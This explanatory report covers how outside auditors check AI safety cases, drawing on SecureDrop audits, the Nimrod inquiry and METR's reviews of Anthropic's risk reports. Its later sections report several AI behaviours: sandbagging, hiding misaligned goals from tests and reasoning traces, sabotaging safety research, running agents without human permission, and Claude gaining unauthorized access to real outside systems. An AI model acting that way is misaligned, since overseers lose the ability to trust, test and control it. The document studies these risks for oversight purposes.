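Some of this is ordinary legal caution, but it also accurately describes what happened with version 0.3. Even when auditors find a weakness, they may not have time to learn how bad it is. In 2015, iSEC noticed weak encryption in a monitoring program that SecureDrop uses, a finding that the Freedom of the Press Foundation at first withheld from the public report. iSEC did not try to build a working attack. The foundation's *Publishing the unredacted SecureDrop 0.3.4 audit report* called this unsurprising, given the "limited duration" of the work and its focus on SecureDrop itself.

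The foundation's developers can review any part of the code at any time, including parts an auditor has already approved. They found the installer flaw this way, although it took them more than two years. They also know the software better than an outsider who is new to it. But they may share the assumptions of whoever wrote the code, and the foundation cannot offer its own engineers' work as independent evidence.

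The foundation also runs a bug bounty program, which typically rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws privately. When the foundation published the 2015 audit, it asked researchers to use the program or send an encrypted email so that it could protect newsrooms before a flaw became public. Elliptic TAO Team had given it no advance warning. Unlike an audit, a bounty has no end date, and researchers can report flaws in whatever version newsrooms are running. But researchers choose what to examine, so the foundation can't count on them to check a new component before its release.

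## What would an auditor of a safety case check?

An auditor of SecureDrop looks for mistakes in code. A safety case is a developer's argument that a model is safe enough, so its auditor has to check whether the reasoning holds and whether the evidence describes the model that people will use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that people making such an argument tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Much of the auditor's work is therefore to look for what the developer missed.

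### The parts of a safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Their template contains:

- A top claim, which is what the developer wants to show. It is usually too broad to test directly.
- Sub-claims, which break the top claim down until each piece is specific enough to test, for example that the model scored below a certain level on a certain set of exercises.
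- Evidence, such as test results, expert opinions, company records and outside reviews.
- Arguments, which explain why the evidence supports a claim. A common one replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier: the model fails a set of hacking exercises, so it would also fail against a real target.
- Assumptions, which have to be true for an argument to work. In this case, the exercises have to resemble real attacks.
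- A scope, meaning the harms and uses that the case covers and the ones it leaves out.
- Known objections, or "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Goemans and colleagues list several against their own template. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on.

### An invented example

The following example is fictional, including all its numbers. A developer wants to release a model called M. Its top claim is that M cannot give an untrained person serious help in breaking into a water company's control systems. The argument goes like this:

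1. M would be giving serious help if it raised a beginner to the level of a junior security professional.
2. A set of 100 hacking exercises is a fair stand-in for the real task. Junior professionals solve 40 of them on average without AI, so the threshold is 40.
3. Beginners using M solved 22.
4. Better prompts and tools, which people might discover after the release, could add at most 10.
5. That makes 32, which leaves 8 points to spare.

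An auditor would first check exactly what the top claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for a precise definition of the harm, a description of the system and its surroundings, and a justified period of validity. For M, the auditor would need to know which checkpoint the developer tested, whether M can browse the web or run programs, and what new evidence would make the developer withdraw the claim. The auditor would also ask why the developer chose water companies and untrained attackers. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

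To check the threshold of 40, the auditor would ask for the junior professionals' individual results. If their scores ranged from 25 to 55, a beginner who reached 32 with M's help would already outperform some of them, and 40 would be too high a threshold. The auditor would also ask how hard the professionals tried, since people in a study may be less determined than real attackers.

The auditor would ask to see every exercise the developer considered, including those it dropped. Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, where the player must find text hidden in a computer system. These are easy to score, but they might measure skill at puzzles more than ability to attack a real target.

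To check the score of 22, the auditor would ask for full transcripts and the scoring rules, and would consider how much chance could have affected the result. If the 100 exercises are a random sample of those the developer could have set, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 100), or about 4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 30. At the top of that range, adding 10 points for better prompts brings the total to 40, which leaves no margin. With 400 exercises, the range would be half as wide.

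The 10 points for better prompts are the weakest number in the argument. The auditor would ask how M's score changed as the testers improved their methods. If it went from 12 to 20, then 21, then 22, more effort probably wouldn't have added much. If it went from 10 to 14, then 18, then 22, the testers stopped while they were still making progress. Goemans and colleagues say that testers who need to get the most out of a model should continue until the gains become small, and should also try training the model further on relevant examples. Even then, a government's hackers might have better examples to train it on. If someone outside the company found a way to add 20 points, the total would be 42 and the claim would be false. The developer could allow for this by lowering the threshold, but M would already fail at a threshold of 30.

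M might also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training can bring out hidden abilities, but it doesn't always work, so the auditor would ask what else the developer did to rule out sandbagging.

M's safety case is an inability argument, the simplest kind. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on arguments like this, but not later ones, because more capable models will eventually cross the thresholds. Once a model does, its developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attacker, or that the model would reliably refuse to help. An auditor would have to test those claims too, and one successful attack could refute them.

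### Four jobs that people call an audit

People use the word "audit" for at least four different jobs, and each would catch different problems with M.

An auditor could check whether the developer followed its own safety policy. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An adequacy review assesses whether the policy and the company's implementation of it are good enough. They prefer "review" to "audit" because an audit usually involves a more formal process and gives more confidence in the result.

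If M's developer has a policy of running hacking tests before each release, it would pass a compliance review by running them, even if its 10-point allowance was a guess. Vague policies are even easier to comply with. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which is a commitment no company could break. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the policy into a list of specific controls and checking whether the company has put each one in place.

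Reviewers could draw on organization charts, internal reports, staff interviews and the company's code. Employees might withhold information for fear of retaliation, but they might also tell an outsider about problems they hadn't raised with senior management. It is hard to find one firm with all the necessary skills. The big accounting firms have long experience of checking compliance but know little about frontier AI, while the reverse is true of organizations that test models, such as METR. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that the two kinds of organization could work together.

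The other three jobs deal with the safety claims themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's reasoning or repeat its tests. In a robustness assessment, they test the same claims with their own methods.

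Barrett and colleagues describe in detail how to check the reasoning, based on their review of a safety case from Google DeepMind. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the case separately so that they wouldn't all settle on the same objections. After listing every defeater they could find, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against key parts of the developer's case. They also recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and then compare their answer with the developer's.

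They also asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. M's score of 22 is what you'd expect from a weak model, but a strong model with poor prompts might also get it. The score therefore supports the claim only weakly until the auditor knows how good the prompts were. The two reviewers who tried this method found that it made them think more carefully, but that the results weren't directly useful.

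Repeating the tests can reveal errors that nobody could find by reading the argument, such as a fault in the scoring or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need nearly the same version of the model and the original prompts, which can be hard to get. Models respond somewhat randomly, so a second run on M might give 19 or 25 even if nobody made a mistake. If the exercises measure the wrong thing, repeating them won't correct the error.

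Running new tests avoids this problem. Outsiders could write their own exercises, try to get more out of M with their own prompts and tools, or attack its safeguards as a malicious user would. If beginners using M scored 45 with the outsiders' prompts, the developer's claim would be in serious doubt. If they scored 24, the claim would be more believable, but how much more would depend on the outsiders' skill and whether they had enough time. Few people are good at both hacking and getting the most out of AI models.

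Developers also hire outsiders to design tests that their own staff lack the expertise for. This is useful, but the outsiders are doing the developer's work, so they would have a conflict of interest if they later audited the results.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor who reads a summary and one who spends a year inside the company could both report finding no serious problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence to place in such a conclusion.

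| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Can query several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
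| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

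Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their dates for the top two levels depend on major investment beginning soon, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organizations would benefit from more demand for audits.

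At AAL-1, auditors could test M themselves, but they would largely have to accept the developer's account of where the threshold of 40 came from. At AAL-2, they could look at the records behind that account, rerun a sample of the tests, and check that customers are getting the same model. They could find carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they might well miss a bad result that the developer had deliberately hidden. Auditors would expect to catch most concealment only at AAL-3.

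The higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit could be right about M but miss that the developer's staff use a more dangerous, unreleased model, or that thieves could easily steal M's weights and run it without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" because they come from treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

SecureDrop's audits don't fit neatly on this scale. X41's 2026 audit was brief even for AAL-1, but X41 could read all the code of the software it audited. Brundage and colleagues expect full access to a company's models only at AAL-3.

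### What replaces the parts of a code audit

An auditor of a safety case has the written argument, records of training and testing, and some access to the model, but nothing that fully replaces source code. It can even be unclear what is being audited. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to specify whether "the model" includes its tools, memory and safety filters. SecureDrop's auditors could settle this by naming a version of the code. For AI, auditors at AAL-2 would compare statistical patterns in the behavior of the audited and deployed models to confirm that they are the same.

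Severity ratings like X41's don't carry over well either. In a safety case, it is natural to rate a problem by how much it weakens the top claim. A 2-point scoring error wouldn't defeat M's case, but if nobody had tested the junior professionals, the developer would have no threshold and therefore no argument. Barrett and colleagues rate evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They also borrow a car industry method that rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily they can control it. Neither is an accepted scale for AI audit findings.

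Retesting a model may take much longer than retesting a few lines of code. If M's developer retrained M to make it worse at hacking, the auditors would have to repeat the 100 exercises, with at least as much effort put into the prompts as before. They would also need to repeat other tests to look for side effects. Some repairs, such as a better study of the junior professionals, affect only the argument, and the auditors could just read the new version. But a single round of comments, before any reply from the developer, took Barrett and colleagues four person-months.

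A statement of coverage is easier to adapt. It could list the claims the auditors examined, which of the four jobs they did on each, and the systems they left out. Brundage and colleagues would add the assumptions behind the conclusion and the conditions that would invalidate it, such as a change to the model.

There is no agreed standard for most of this. The Frontier Model Forum says it describes its members' practices because prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". Carmakers can follow an international safety standard, ISO 26262. Even the meaning of severe harm is unsettled. Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own definition, which includes incidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people. Another definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, starts at thousands of deaths. No rule sets how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, or how much risk is acceptable.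 Two competent auditors could therefore agree on every fact about M and still disagree about whether a margin of 8 points is enough.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked or overflowed onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defense technology company, as the independent adviser.

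Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the hot pipe. At meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years.

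An auditor could have discovered that so many hazards were still open just by reading the reports. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The Nimrod case is therefore little evidence of how well a thorough audit works, but it does show that an outside firm can approve a safety case without checking it, and that people may then rely on the approval. Publishing the full audit report, as SecureDrop's maintainers promised to do, offers some protection against this.

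Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, also criticized military safety cases in general. Outside consultants often wrote them, sometimes without having seen the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped with the Nimrod safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Audits tended to look at the process and ignore the substance. A safety consultant had told an earlier inquiry into a British rail disaster that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Compliance reviews of AI developers could easily have the same weakness.

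Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be shorter, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft helping to write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because the writers should be managing risks instead of assuming safety. In December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). But according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the ministry was among the authorities that considered risk cases and rejected them.

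*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that safety cases turn into "paper safety" when companies write them to justify a finished product, and that developers should begin them early enough to change the design. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that gathering evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) raises a related problem with audits: outside reviewers are a good defense against bias, but they usually arrive near the end.

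*DesCert* (2022) puts more of the blame on complexity. The Nimrod's safety case distracted people from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it. A case that covered every possible failure in full detail wouldn't help, because no evaluator would have the resources to find all its flaws. For M, this suggests an auditor should be wary of a very long safety case, even a careful one.

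Haddon-Cave's review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the Nimrod fire. This is plausible because BAE Systems had already listed the fire risk. But defenders of safety cases could say the same after almost any failure, so they also need evidence that the method works in practice. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) says the evidence that safety cases improve safety is inconclusive, and blames the Nimrod failure partly on the organization that produced the case.

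## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments shown?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk. It agreed every time that the risk was low but often thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. The reviews led Anthropic to correct and rewrite parts of its reports, and the first probably contributed to changes in how it trains models. None of them gave METR the power to stop a release.

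| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw besides the public report | METR's view of the risk | METR's view of the argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report, internal records, written and spoken answers | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Agreed | Several weak subclaims |
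| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Some non-public material | Agreed | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models was low in July 2026 | Internal version of the report | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research was low in July 2026 | Private report, internal data, staff interviews | Agreed, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold | Understated how much research had sped up |

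### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice for a document that its policy would require once its models became more capable. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, that a misaligned model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use, was "very low, but not completely negligible". They avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below some fixed level.

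The argument relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while carrying them out, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then examined nine specific ways sabotage could happen and argued that each added little risk.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers checked Anthropic's report. They read the unredacted version, sample data from earlier tests, and a critique by an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed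 only one interview when it wrote the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One item on the list led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic used this "chain of thought" as evidence about the model's intentions. But if training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may keep them but learn not to write them down. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An outsider would have struggled to discover this from the report or by testing the model.

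METR's main disagreement was about the same kind of evidence. It thought that Opus 4 could in theory pursue misaligned goals and recognize tests almost by instinct, without spelling out either in its reasoning. The model could then behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. METR still thought this was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant. The published version lists 12, 3 of them significant. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues, and some of the 12 were new. Bowman and colleagues say that writing the report and working with the reviewers led them to revise their account of how sabotage could happen, and supported training changes meant to keep the models' reasoning honest and easy to monitor. Anthropic's internal team was reviewing the report at the same time,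 so it's hard to know how much of this was due to METR.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version from February 11, 2026 and another from March 3. It published both reviews and recommends the first, because that one judges the report as METR originally received it. A reader who saw only the second review might credit Anthropic with evidence or reasoning that it added only after METR's comments.

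METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its reviewers had read five passages that the public couldn't see and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They were "uncertain" about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. They expected the model to recognize that many of the test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some mild misbehavior, and METR thought the assessment might have missed other, possibly worse, behavior too.

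The other major disagreement was about what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to work alone was a small survey of its own employees. METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. It also wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail at, so that others could check the predictions.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers working before a release would not have that evidence. If METR had reviewed the same report before the launch, it might have asked for more testing or reached a less confident conclusion.

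Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how well Opus 4.6 could finish a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The company privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide things, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

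METR also questioned whether some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the tasks for this. It gave METR more results and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which Anthropic staff had given a basic check by hand. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. The published review includes issues that Anthropic settled or reduced with private answers, so readers can see what METR raised, but not always how Anthropic answered.

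### Agreement with an inadequate argument

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating the work of scientists and engineers in any field, including AI development. In May, METR wrote that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had again relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before it could fully automate it.

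METR agreed with the conclusion of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's original Risk Report, but probably would have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic revised the section, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

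The section failed as a safety case, even though METR thought its conclusion was true. A pass-or-fail rating would have hidden this. METR avoids the problem by rating most claims separately on whether the developer gave enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, and whether METR agrees.

### Four companies over one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed AI agents (models that can carry out tasks by themselves) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR made its own assessment rather than checking an argument that a developer had written. The report covered February 16 to March 16, regardless of what the companies released in that time. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

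METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The tests of means included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, according to its June 2026 progress report. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made the operation very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

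This approach can catch risks that a review before each public release would miss, because companies use powerful models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. METR also doesn't have to limit itself to the claims a developer chooses to make. But readers learn less about any one company, because METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four, and each company could have details about itself removed or made anonymous.

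The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until they approved the use of their non-public information, they could leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account.

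### The August 2026 risk report

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August report. The report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, and based it entirely on the internal version of the report.

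The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples in the non-public version, they also had a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than they would have had from the public evidence alone.

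This is an inability argument, so it will stop working as the models improve. Only the parts of the case that Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing would then remain. Anthropic lists some related limitations in the report, including that its models might be better at hiding things, or more aware of being tested, than it believes.

METR gave the section on automated research much more attention. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and time with researchers. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic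 had set.

In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not clearly false, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how close the estimate was to 2.

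METR also made its own estimate. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

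On November 10, five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's work may have influenced this, but Anthropic said it based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement therefore doesn't settle whether METR was right about July's models.

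### What developers commission before a release

Before a release, outside groups mostly test the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI had them test how well the model could work alone, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack into computer systems. It gave them early checkpoints, and gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards or access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes asking biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that never refuses. The experts scored how much its answers would help a novice.

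Other developers commission similar tests. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. When METR reviewed the sabotage report, it got permission to discuss those results with Apollo. Anthropic also cited outside testing as evidence in its argument about Opus 4.6.

Tests like these show what a model did under certain conditions. Someone still has to judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion, and METR's most serious objections to the Opus 4.6 report were about that step. But tests can also support a conclusion that the developer's argument doesn't, as METR's did on automated research.

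OpenAI's third kind of assessment, which it calls a methodology review, falls between the other two. It used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model after release, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss itself to test how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology and hacking. Few organizations outside the big developers could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR, to review its methods and results.

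The assessors spent several weeks reviewing test records and details of the retraining, and their recommendations led OpenAI to change its final procedure. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Of these examples, this is the closest to SecureDrop's promise, because the comments arrived while OpenAI could still act on them and before anyone depended on the model. But the assessors reviewed only how OpenAI had answered one question, rather than the whole case for releasing gpt-oss.

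Google DeepMind has opened a full safety case to outside reviewers. The account by Barrett and colleagues ends before any reply from the company, so readers can't tell from it whether the review led DeepMind to change anything.

### Have the reviews changed anything?

Outside reviews have most clearly changed the reports. Anthropic corrected what it had said about training pressure, revised two reports after METR's comments, and gave METR new evidence that resolved some of its objections. Cases where a review changed the main conclusion are harder to find. METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk every time, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who thought the risk was high.

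METR became more critical of Anthropic's arguments between October 2025 and October 2026, though its opinion of the risk stayed about the same. Anthropic's work didn't necessarily get worse. It is harder to make a safety case for more capable models, METR may have raised its standards, and the reviews covered different kinds of risk. The October 2026 reviewers also worked only from the report, whereas in earlier reviews Anthropic could sometimes clear up a problem by answering questions.

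The prospect of a review can have an effect before the review starts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. METR hadn't pointed out the gap. As with the question about training pressure, Anthropic found the mistake because it had to prepare information for an outsider.

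It's hard to say how much the reviews have improved safeguards. The changes to training after the pilot report are the best example, but Anthropic was also getting advice from its own team. Many of METR's recommendations are for better evidence, such as harder tests or larger surveys. Better evidence would make a dangerous model easier to notice, but the developer would still have to respond.

### Can a reviewer stop a release?

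METR's reviews of Anthropic couldn't have delayed the models they covered, because Anthropic was already using those models. OpenAI says outside assessments have helped shape its deployment decisions, but its gpt-oss example describes a changed method and doesn't mention an assessor with the right to block a launch.

A very critical review of an Anthropic report wouldn't automatically stop a release either, because the company can still argue that the benefits justify the risk. SecureDrop's promise similarly didn't guarantee that a critical audit would stop a release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief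 executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A reviewer without a veto can still warn the public if the developer lets it publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section, Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, which gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

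Dmytro Syzov's *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (2026), a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, says that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. It also says that Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

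Anthropic compares this arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair description of METR's formal power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its objections and hope that Anthropic, or someone with power over it, acts on them.

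## Which changes to a model call for a new audit?

A developer should ask for a new audit when a change might have made one of the safety case's claims false. It is hard to know which changes could do that, because nobody can produce a readable list of the differences between two versions of a model, as programmers can for two versions of a program. Experiments also show that a small amount of training can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

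### What can change after a review

The weights are only one part of the system that people use, and a developer can change some of the other parts in minutes.

| Change | What it does | Claims it reopens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | Alters the weights | Nearly all: what the model can do, what it refuses to do, whether it has harmful goals |
| New system prompt | Alters the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | How the model behaves, and sometimes how well it performs |
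| New tools or agent software | Lets the model browse, run programs or work for longer without help | What the model can do, and how much damage it could cause |
| More computing time per answer | Lets the model reason for longer or try many answers and pick the best | What the model can do, including hiding its actions |
| Different safety filters | Blocks more or fewer requests | Whether the safeguards would stop an attacker |
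| Wider access | Brings in new users, such as governments or other AI companies | Who might misuse the model, and whether the developer would notice |
| Use inside the company before release | Gives staff a newer model, often with more permissions | Whether the developer would catch sabotage of its own work |

Even a tiny change to a prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, quoted in Willison (2026), adding one sentence to the prompt for small coding tasks raised the share of runs in which the model merged duplicated code from under 10% to about 75%. This behavior is harmless, but a safety claim could depend on a behavior that is just as sensitive to the prompt.

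Extra computing time can undermine a claim about what a model can't do. Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought that very expensive agent software, such as software that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, could plausibly make the same model reliable on many hour-long programming tasks. METR didn't think this created much sabotage risk, partly because of the cost and partly because sabotage would require much greater abilities.

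Some important changes never reach the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system, Model 2. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A safety case can also fail when the system hasn't changed. For instance, researchers might show that a model of the same ability can fool the tests the developer relied on.

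### Why auditors can't just read the differences

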